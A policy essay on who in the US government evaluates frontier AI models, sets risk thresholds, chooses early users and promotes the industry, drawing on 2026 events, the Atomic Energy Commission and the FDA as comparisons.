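# Should the Body That Evaluates Frontier AI Models Also Decide Who May Use Them?

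## Evaluation, access and promotion: who does what in the United States

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading American ones come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them, an ability that can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. Largely for this reason, governments have begun to test frontier models before their public release.

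In 2026 the United States federal government went further. It barred foreigners from two models, asked a developer to hold a third back from general release, and helped choose which organisations get new models first. Over the same months the administration promoted the American AI industry and promised to keep it in the lead. People disagree about whether one authority should test models, choose their users and promote the industry. Congress has faced a similar question before. In 1954 it gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Commission did both until 1975, when a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulating.

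### One model, three jobs

*Evaluation* means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. In an invented example, testers give a company's newly finished model 100 tasks, each of which is to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software, and the model completes 62. The testers also use prompts to try to get around its safeguards, and succeed in 5 of 200 attempts. These results are findings, which another team could check using the same tasks.

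Next, somebody compares the score of 62 with a threshold. If the threshold is 50, the model counts as dangerous enough for special handling. Choosing the threshold is much harder than making this comparison, because the choice depends on how much risk one will accept for how much benefit, which no test can determine. So it matters who sets the threshold, even if nobody disputes the score.

Then someone chooses the first users. Suppose 200 organisations want the model, including a hospital chain, a French telephone company and a start-up that competes with the developer, but only 20 will get it this month. Deciding which 20, and when the other 180 may follow, is an *access decision*. Those chosen first get a few weeks' head start in repairing their own systems, and probably in building products on the model too.

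*Promotion* is a government duty to help an industry or technology grow, which here includes keeping the United States in the lead in AI. It has no step of its own in this story, but it can make the people who carry out the other steps more lenient or stricter. An official whose superiors want American models on the market quickly has a reason to prefer a threshold of 70, which would let this model through. One who thinks the lead depends on keeping strong models out of foreign hands has a reason to prefer 50, and a list that leaves out the French telephone company.

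Developers also test their own models, but they have a stake in the results, which is part of the appeal of government testing. A commentator quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* thought the labs had good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", and concluded that the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself.

### What "conflict of interest" can mean

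Three different complaints go by this name, and they call for different cures.

One kind of conflict of interest is financial, as when the official who picks the first 20 users owns shares in the developer or in a start-up that wants to be on the list. The usual remedy is for the official to sell the shares or hand the case to a colleague, which doesn't require redesigning the agency.

Another conflict of interest arises when an agency has a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it. Even if every official is honest and owns no shares, the agency can favor one duty because budgets and careers depend on it more than on the other. Replacing an official doesn't help, because the successor inherits the same two duties. The usual proposal is structural separation, which means placing the functions in different agencies rather than in different offices of one agency.

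The remaining complaint is prejudgment. For example, the head of the testing team might spend a month telling colleagues that a model is too dangerous to release, then chair the panel that decides on its release. Even with no money at stake and no second mission, this person has a position to defend. Lawyers call the remedy separation of functions, which means that those who investigate or argue a case should not also decide it. An agency can often do this internally by keeping its testers and deciders apart.

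An agency can have competing missions without prejudging cases, and the reverse is also possible. An agency with safety as its only duty has no competing missions, but it may still prejudge every case that its own testers bring. One that separates its testers from its deciders but answers for the industry's growth avoids prejudgment but has competing missions. Shareholdings would be a problem under any design, so the argument about who should hold the three jobs is mostly about competing missions and prejudgment.

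### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The federal government was testing models before the president's 2026 order on the subject. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests and did not include every frontier company. In May 2026 the department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The department's evaluation centre, CAISI, had become CAISSI by November.

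President Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He had postponed an earlier version in May. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the final version cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry.

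Section 3 of the order covers all the steps in the invented example. The Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and Homeland Security share the lead. The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking. Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The three departments must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Commerce Department through NIST. CAISI does not appear by name. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about this.

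Section 3(a) requires the lead departments to develop and maintain a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They had 60 days, until 1 August. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The process measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was very good at designing toxins but poor at hacking.

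A model above a certain level on the benchmark is a "covered frontier model", but the order gives no figure and no further definition. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order clearly has the NSA director set the threshold. It is less clear whether the director also rules on each model, because the next paragraph only has developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model in development meets the designation.

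Because the test is secret, developers cannot score their own models, so the law firm Latham & Watkins advises those whose models have significant cyber skills to expect to have to ask the government. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), points out that classification also gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without telling the public. In the example, somebody could raise the threshold from 50 to 70, and outsiders would not know that there had been an argument or that a promoter had won it.

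**Government access.** Under section 3(b) of the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The partners then get the model before the public does, and the order does not limit how long that period can last. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to get closer security help, but also more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. It adds that a federal store of such details could attract attackers.

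The framework should also let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, which makes access a joint decision. The order sets no criteria for partners, does not specify how many there can be, and has no rule for what happens if the developer wants a partner that the government does not. As Tom's Hardware observed, the agencies that review a model are also involved in choosing the partners. A rejected applicant has no remedy under the order, since section 5 denies that the order creates any right enforceable against the government.

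**The denial of licensing power.** Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what officials can base on section 3. They keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly leaves untouched. What "voluntary" means in law when the same government holds such powers is a question for administrative lawyers, but it arose in practice ten days later.

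The promotional aim appears in the order's title and opening. In section 1, Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", speaks of enhancing "our global AI dominance", and declares it US policy to promote AI innovation and security together. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as having dual goals. More tellingly, promotion reappears in section 3, where the stated purpose of choosing trusted partners is "to promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An official who follows the text will therefore weigh the industry's growth when deciding who gets a dangerous model first.

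Some of the evaluators are also customers. Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Research Service, it directs the national security agencies, including the NSA, to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA has a reason to want accurate tests because it will rely on the models. It also has a reason to want strong models built and to get them before others do.

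### June 2026: the export controls and GPT-5.6

In early June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more advanced Claude Mythos 5. On Friday 12 June, according to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's guardrails. The president shared the concern, and his team imposed export restrictions the same day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the restrictions barred all non-US nationals from using either model, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it did so.

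The classified benchmark in the order was not due for another seven weeks. The evaluation behind the decision was a finding by researchers about one model's safeguards, which reached the White House through the head of another large technology company. The finding may well have been right, but the government published no score or threshold, and the controls covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The Commerce Department made the access decision, although the order had given it only a consulting role.

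Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that the president had just denied creating a licensing regime for AI models when his administration moved to create one. Section 3(c) technically remained intact because the government used export controls and did not rely on section 3, but this distinction made little difference to Anthropic's customers.

NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* reports that the controls were first relaxed in part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the rest by letter on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing the ban. Chatham House saw a pattern of flip-flopping. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described a purpose behind it, at least for foreigners: frontier models were becoming instruments of American influence, and the White House was judging allies by how they could help the United States win the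 AI race. If that account is fair, access and promotion had already merged, and the promotional motive led to tighter control.

On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 models would go only to a small group at first. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it bad news that the launch would be a limited preview "at the request of the US government" instead of the open launch the company had planned. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI also said that this kind of government involvement should not become "the long-term default".

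Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the users. OpenAI's statement referred to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials saw the list. RANE wrote that the federal government had vetted the partners. The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI just told officials the names or asked for their approval. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress interprets this as formalising government approval of public releases. That is a lot to infer from a reporter's phrase, though it is hard to see why OpenAI would have waited for a signal it did not need.

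### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

Until then the developers had run their own early-access schemes. Anthropic offered its Mythos cybersecurity model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar consortium called Daybreak. In mid-July the administration launched its own programme, Gold Eagle, to find and fix software vulnerabilities with private companies.

The executive order already provided for a clearinghouse of this kind. Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form one with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director for the technical work of coordinating the search for vulnerabilities, verifying them, and prioritizing the release of patches. The section contains nothing about choosing who may use a model.

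On 17 July CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would do that too. The story, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter for the general claim that the administration was dictating which companies could get the latest models. It cited only one unnamed person for the claim that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving which companies get access, and only one person for the statement that future rollouts will need "explicit government approval" of the partners.

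A White House official flatly denied the report to CNBC, saying that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases, that any testing or meetings are voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...". This is partly compatible with the report, since a company could be free to pick its release date while the government vetted its early users. But "scope" naturally includes who gets a model, and on that point either the official or the source is wrong. As CNBC noted in the same story, the official's account also fits badly with the previous month, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic.

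Other outlets soon repeated the claim with more confidence. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* stated as fact that partner lists now require approval, and argued that the government had acquired "de facto distribution authority" over frontier AI without legislation. The article interprets CNBC's reporting and adds no new source. The available evidence shows only that a well-connected news organisation reported an approval requirement, that the White House denied approving releases, and that no public document confirms or refutes the requirement.

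The promoters also complained. On the day of the CNBC story, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model that largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race", arguing that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. RANE had warned in June that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. So people cited the goal of leading the race to argue for restricting access in June and for loosening it in July.

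### The unpublished framework

The departments finished the voluntary framework at about the deadline. On 4 August White House staff reviewed it with companies, and the administration indicated that nobody else would see it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies at the review. Fortune (2026) added Google, Meta and Nvidia, and reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. The public did not learn which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that researchers, policymakers, allied governments and uninvited companies would have to guess how it works.

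Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published cyber benchmark would show attackers what the government considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just below the danger threshold. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework, because rules on how to apply for partner status, or on which official decides, wouldn't help a hacker.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a left-right coalition wanted the White House framework released, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers (those who let anyone download their models) out of the preview. The title refers to a worry about competition. If only the large companies know the rules, the rules favour them even if the wording is neutral. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed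 that month that the administration had still not released the framework.

Meanwhile, businesses were trying to join the trusted-partner programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described general confusion about the programme outside the administration. The executive order presents early access as a way to secure hospitals, banks and utilities, and section 2 specifically mentions rural hospitals and community banks. It is not public whether the list includes such institutions or consists mainly of large technology customers. It is also not known whether foreign governments can qualify.

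### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan, built around independent audits and internal controls, that keeps the United States on a self-regulatory course. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though other accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry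 accord*).

Trump also promoted the AI industry that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he backed a rapid build-out of data centres despite local objections and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, having just told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is unclear whether the Force is the board he had in mind. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff,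 Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the Force is supposed to consult, which range from consumers and religious organisations to the AI companies.

The Force's declared purpose is partly promotional. Trump said it would help ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting US interests. Its members include Bessent, whose department is one of the three that lead on section 3 of the executive order; Michael, from the Department of War, which houses the NSA; and Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. No public document gives the Force a say over test results, the threshold or the partner lists. But the competing-missions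 problem now applies to individual office-holders, because officials responsible for those matters, or for the people who handle them, also belong to a body meant to help keep America ahead.

Most recently, members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on a set of deadlines, which the White House published. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

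The auditors are a new kind of evaluator, and the companies they examine will hire them. That creates a separate conflict of interest, closer to the financial kind, because an auditor has money at stake in keeping a client. None of the dated commitments deals with who may use a model.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters account run by The Jerusalem Post, reports that AI companies had recently discovered weaknesses in cryptography. According to the White House, the Force's members and the companies together "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may be sound, but the public heard it from a body with a duty to promote the industry and from the companies that had made the discoveries.

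### Who holds each job

In the table, "official" means a government text or a public government statement or act supports the entry, "reported" means the entry rests on journalists' sources, and "unknown" means no public evidence settles it.

| Job | Who holds it, as of early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: classified cyber benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with others (Federal Register) | Official; methods and results are secret |
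| Evaluation: testing by agreement | The Commerce Department, with several developers (Axios, Congressional Research Service) | Official |
| Evaluation: external audits under the accord | Auditors whom the companies hire (Stan) | Official, voluntary; auditors' names unknown |
| Setting the threshold | The director of the NSA (Federal Register) | Official; the level is secret |
| Ruling on whether a particular model is covered | "The Federal Government", at the developer's request (Federal Register) | Official in outline; the responsible official is unclear |
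| Access: choosing trusted partners | Developers and the government jointly (Federal Register) | Official; criteria and names unknown |
| Access: final approval of partner lists | The White House, through Gold Eagle (CNBC) | Reported, from one unnamed person; the White House denies approving releases |
| Access: date and scope of public release | The companies, according to the White House (CNBC) | Official position; reports of a "green light" for GPT-5.6 point the other way |
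| Access: use by foreigners | The Commerce Department, through export controls, in June 2026 (Chatham House) | Official; whether it would do so again is unknown |
| Promotion | The president and the agencies under the order (Federal Register); the Super Intelligence Force (The American Bazaar) | Official |
| Any power of the Force over tests, thresholds or partner lists | No public document assigns one | Unknown |

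## The case for putting all three jobs in one authority

At least six offices share the jobs in that table, and some people think that division is the problem. In June 2026, one office tested Anthropic's models, several others argued about them, and the Commerce Secretary imposed the export ban. An authority with all three jobs could have tested the models and made the decision itself, and it would have been accountable for the result.

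Few people publicly defend putting all three jobs in one authority. The White House denies that it approves releases, and PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing. The available arguments are therefore partial, and most come from people who want to combine two of the jobs.

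### The lesson of 1954

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security think tank, wrote *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) for The National Interest. Their account starts in December 1953, when President Eisenhower warned the United Nations that the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The next year Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission.

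De La Bruyère and Picarsic credit this framework with safely keeping the United States ahead in civilian and military nuclear technology for generations. They conclude that a country with a great-power challenger and a disruptive technology needs "a centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages commercial development. On this view, a regulator that wants the industry to succeed is an advantage because it will write rules that companies can meet. A company that deals with one regulator also knows whose rules apply.

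Their history supports this less well than they suggest. The Commission held both duties for only about twenty of the seventy years since 1954. For the other fifty, a regulator without the promotional duty has done the licensing, so success over the whole period can't show which arrangement was responsible. The Spectator Australia uses the same two agencies to argue the opposite, warning against giving all of AI to a single regulator, though it also considers America's light regulation of the early internet a folly. The 1954 example is also about regulating companies, which doesn't by itself show that the regulator should test models and pick their first users.

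### One front door

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, moved partway towards a merger in June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". It would test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, serve as the industry's main contact in government, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick's department also runs export controls, so it had a role in all three jobs.

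The Commerce Department openly treats some access decisions as a way to promote American AI. When it let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, it announced that the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance". Those approvals covered chips, but a year after Lutnick's statement the department also decided which nationalities could use the model Fable 5.

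Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because CAISI was to hold models to national security standards without letting those standards limit innovators. A defender would answer that an office with both aims has a reason to look for safeguards that place little burden on companies.

OpenAI had asked for something similar that March. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed a "front door" to the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department, that would bring together experts on national security and on economic competitiveness. Companies that volunteered for testing would get classified intelligence about threats, easier routes to government contracts and protection from state AI laws. The efficiency argument is fair, since explaining the same model to five agencies wastes time. But OpenAI also stood to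 gain from the bargain, because the states had 781 AI-related bills that year by Lehane's count.

### Expertise, secrets and speed

People who have spent weeks testing a model know things that its score doesn't show. In the invented example of a model that completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks, the testers might know that most of the 62 involved old software that few hospitals still run, or that all 5 successful attempts to bypass its safeguards used one trick that a filter could stop. An official at another body who sees only the score will probably choose the first users less well.

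The events of June are good evidence for this. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence. The article describes the ban as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people the president listened to, including Sacks, Wiles and Bessent. Nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to consider CAISI's findings.

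The administration has tried to fix this by moving the testers closer to the deciders. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), says some people expect the change to bring CAISI more prominence, and perhaps a budget larger than its current $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear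 that officials will alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry.

Yet in June the testers already belonged to the department that imposed the ban, and they still were not heard. They lacked a formal say in the decision, which Congress could give them without also asking them to promote the industry.

Secrecy makes it harder for one body to pass its findings to another. The government keeps its cyber benchmark classified, so anyone who acts on a result needs a security clearance and a secure place to read it. Lutnick's statement put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only. An authority that both tested models and chose their users would have fewer findings to pass on.

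The Energy Department already combines scientific research with classified work. Poneman (2024) writes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that it looks after more than 3,700 nuclear warheads and spends $8 billion a year on science. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there, or to the War or State Department. They want CAISI closer to classified work, but they also want it out of the Commerce Department, partly because that department's mission of economic growth could conflict with CAISI's priority of safety.

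A single authority could also decide faster. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software is useful to thieves from the day they get it, so a decision may have to come within days, and each extra agency adds delay. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order doesn't make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, or with what resources. Transformer, drawing on Politico, names seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The head of CAISI held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

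The government imposed the ban in one day, so scattered authority did not stop it from acting fast. Reversing the ban took eighteen days, and according to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles had to press the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. A single office might have checked the facts before acting and corrected itself sooner, which is a better argument for merging the three jobs than speed alone.

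### The release threshold

Expertise, secrecy and speed are reasons to keep testing and access decisions together, but not to add promotion. To justify that third job, defenders of a single authority need an argument about balance, which a small calculation makes precise.

Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model causes harm *H*, and let *B* be the benefit if it does not. The expected gain from release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, which is positive when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, a model is worth releasing if it has less than a 10% chance of causing the harm.

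If the body making the decision is blamed for every harm but gets little credit for benefits, and so counts only a quarter of *B*, its limit falls to 0.25/9.25, or about 2.7%. It would block a model with a 5% risk, although releasing that model has an expected gain of 0.5. If the body instead counts the whole benefit but only a quarter of the harm, its limit is 1/3.25, or about 31%. It would release a model with a 20% risk, at an expected loss of 1.

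A regulator whose only duty is safety may behave like the first body, and a trade ministry may behave like the second. Defenders of a merged authority can argue that a body answerable for both errors will come closest to 10%. It would have to explain why a careless release led to a break-in, and why a hospital that couldn't get the model in time stayed exposed.

The same arithmetic supports the argument for letting testers choose the users. Suppose a general release carries a 20% risk, while a release to 20 vetted organisations carries a 2% risk and keeps 40% of the benefit. The highest acceptable risk for that smaller benefit is 0.4/9.4, or about 4.3%, so only the restricted release is worthwhile. Estimating the 2% risk requires knowing both what the model can do and who the 20 organisations are.

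Rivalry with China changes the numbers again. Lehane warned in 2025 that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since borne this out. If a Chinese company will soon release an equally dangerous model, keeping the American one off the market doesn't prevent all of the harm. If a third of the harm would happen anyway, holding the model back avoids a harm of only 6, and the limit rises to 1/7, or about 14%. Delay also harms security, because defenders get the tool later while attackers may get a foreign equivalent. These are good reasons for the people who decide on access to understand the race. But the one-third figure is a guess, and an official with a duty to win the race has a reason to overestimate it.

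### Unequal blame

A body will take both errors into account only if it expects to answer for both, and a single authority would be easier to hold accountable. Suppose thieves use a newly released model to rob a hospital chain. At present, the NSA could reply that it only set the threshold, the Commerce Department that it only controls exports, and the White House that companies choose their own release dates. Congress could summon the head of a merged authority and get one answer. It could also ask that person how the first users were chosen. When Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first users themselves, they often included major business customers, according to a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews.

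So far, moving the jobs closer to the White House has not made anyone easier to question. The administration's testing framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports, and ABC News says that Congress began asking why in August. A defender of a single authority can fairly blame secrecy rather than the merging of jobs. Still, outsiders can blame a secretive body only for the errors they can see.

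That matters because the 10% result depends on giving benefit and harm equal weight, however small. A body that counts a quarter of the benefit and a quarter of the harm still stops at 10%, since the quarters cancel out. One that counts all of the benefit and a third of the harm goes up to 25%. Adding a duty to promote the industry therefore improves decisions only if officials expect as much blame for a unit of harm as for a unit of lost benefit.

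Growth shows up quickly, in product launches, sales and new data centres, but harm can take longer to appear. A thief may keep a stolen exploit for a year before using it, and a bank may never learn that a model wrote the code used to rob it. By then the official who approved the release may have another job. In these conditions a body with both duties drifts towards the 31% limit, while its promotional duty lets it claim to be balanced.

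A merged body can also be too strict. If investigators trace a spectacular attack to a particular model, the official who released it will be blamed, but few people will notice a hospital that would have repaired its systems if it had been given early access. In June, even an administration committed to American dominance in AI banned two American models over one bypass. A merged body might swing between too strict and too lenient, depending on which error was last in the news.

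The calculation also takes *p* as given, though in a merged authority the organisation making the decision also estimates *p*. An official who wants a release can argue openly for giving the benefit more weight. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a tester under pressure reporting *p* as 8% instead of 12%.

### Balance by statute

Defenders reply that Congress can set the balance by law and then check that the authority follows it. A statute could order the authority to weigh both errors, require it to record its estimates of *p*, *B* and *H* for each decision, and have outside reviewers examine a sample of both its refusals and its releases. Refusals would be harder to review, because nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done.

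OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes some of what a single authority would need. It would make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, give it access to classified computers and have its director report to a cabinet-level official. Developers of the most capable models would have to put them through a CAISI evaluation before release and disclose the findings. But CAISI would only recommend safeguards and would have no power "to approve or block deployments". OpenAI wanted one front door in 2025, but it now wants developers to keep the release decision. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with concentrating responsibility in CAISI and keeping power from accumulating in the NSA, but that also falls well short of giving one body all three jobs.

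One detail of OpenAI's plan shows how easily a statute can favour developers. CAISI would have a legal deadline for each evaluation, and if it missed one for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In the calculation, a missed deadline raises the limit to 100%. The balance would then depend on CAISI's budget, which Transformer puts at about $15 million this year, including part of a loan. One bill would write CAISI's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors have not introduced it.

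Without such a law, officials can change the balance whenever they like. In April, Transformer reports, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Defenders can say that these episodes show the need for a statute. The strength of that reply depends a good deal on how the Commission behaved under the 1954 act, which gave it both duties by statute.

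## The case for an independent regulator that both evaluates and decides

Some reformers want one regulator to test frontier models and rule on their release, but with promotion kept somewhere else.

The usual example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the agency objected in time. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for approval and show that a drug is effective as well as safe. "Independent" here means that the agency has no duty to help drug companies grow. The FDA is still part of the health department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner.

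### One drug, from trial to refusal

Omecamtiv mecarbil is a heart failure drug from the Californian company Cytokinetics. Before testing a new drug in people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial, which the agency can put on hold. The company first runs small trials to find a tolerable dose, then large ones to see whether patients do better.

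*Cardiac Myosin Activation with Omecamtiv Mecarbil in Systolic Heart Failure* (Teerlink et al., 2021) reported the results of the large trial of omecamtiv, which covered 8,232 patients. Over about 22 months, 37.0% of those on the drug had a heart failure emergency or died of heart disease, compared with 39.1% of those on a placebo. The drug made no difference to deaths alone.

Cytokinetics then applied for approval. An applicant gives the FDA its data on each patient, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis instead of trusting the company's summary. Agency doctors review the deaths and side effects, and inspectors can visit the clinics that ran the trial. In December 2022 the FDA consulted an advisory committee of outside experts, who met in public and voted 8 to 3 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The vote did not bind the agency, but in February 2023 it refused approval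 because it did not find one trial with so small an effect persuasive enough. It asked for another trial, which the company began in late 2024.

### Why the power to refuse produces data

Defenders of this design care most about that second trial. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls the FDA's veto "gatekeeping power" in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The company pays for its drug's trials and would rather spend less, so an agency that could only ask for evidence would get whatever the company found convenient. An agency that can refuse approval rarely has to order anything, because the company knows that a weak application earns nothing. The company asks the agency's staff how to design the trial before starting it, so the veto shapes the evidence years before the agency decides. According to Carpenter, this depends on the agency's reputation, since companies must believe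 that it will say no.

An AI regulator could run more of the tests itself, because a copy of a model is much easier to test than a drug. But it would need the developer to hand over the model, preferably along with a version without safeguards, and to wait for the results. Under the present federal scheme, developers do all of this voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

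British experience suggests that an evaluator can get access without a veto. The UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, and none that CAISI discovered. So an evaluator with money and skill can do a lot while companies are willing to cooperate. A veto matters more when a test would delay a profitable launch, or when the first results look bad and the regulator wants a second round of tests.

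### The over-cautious gatekeeper

The main objection is that a pure gatekeeper is blamed for visible harms but not for the benefits people miss. Congress holds hearings if a drug regulator approves a drug that kills people, but if the regulator delays a drug that would have saved as many, the families usually never know. A regulator with these incentives would stop at a 2.7% risk when the right limit was 10%.

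The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more than they gained. The flow of new drugs also fell in Britain in those years, so the law was probably not the only cause of the decline.

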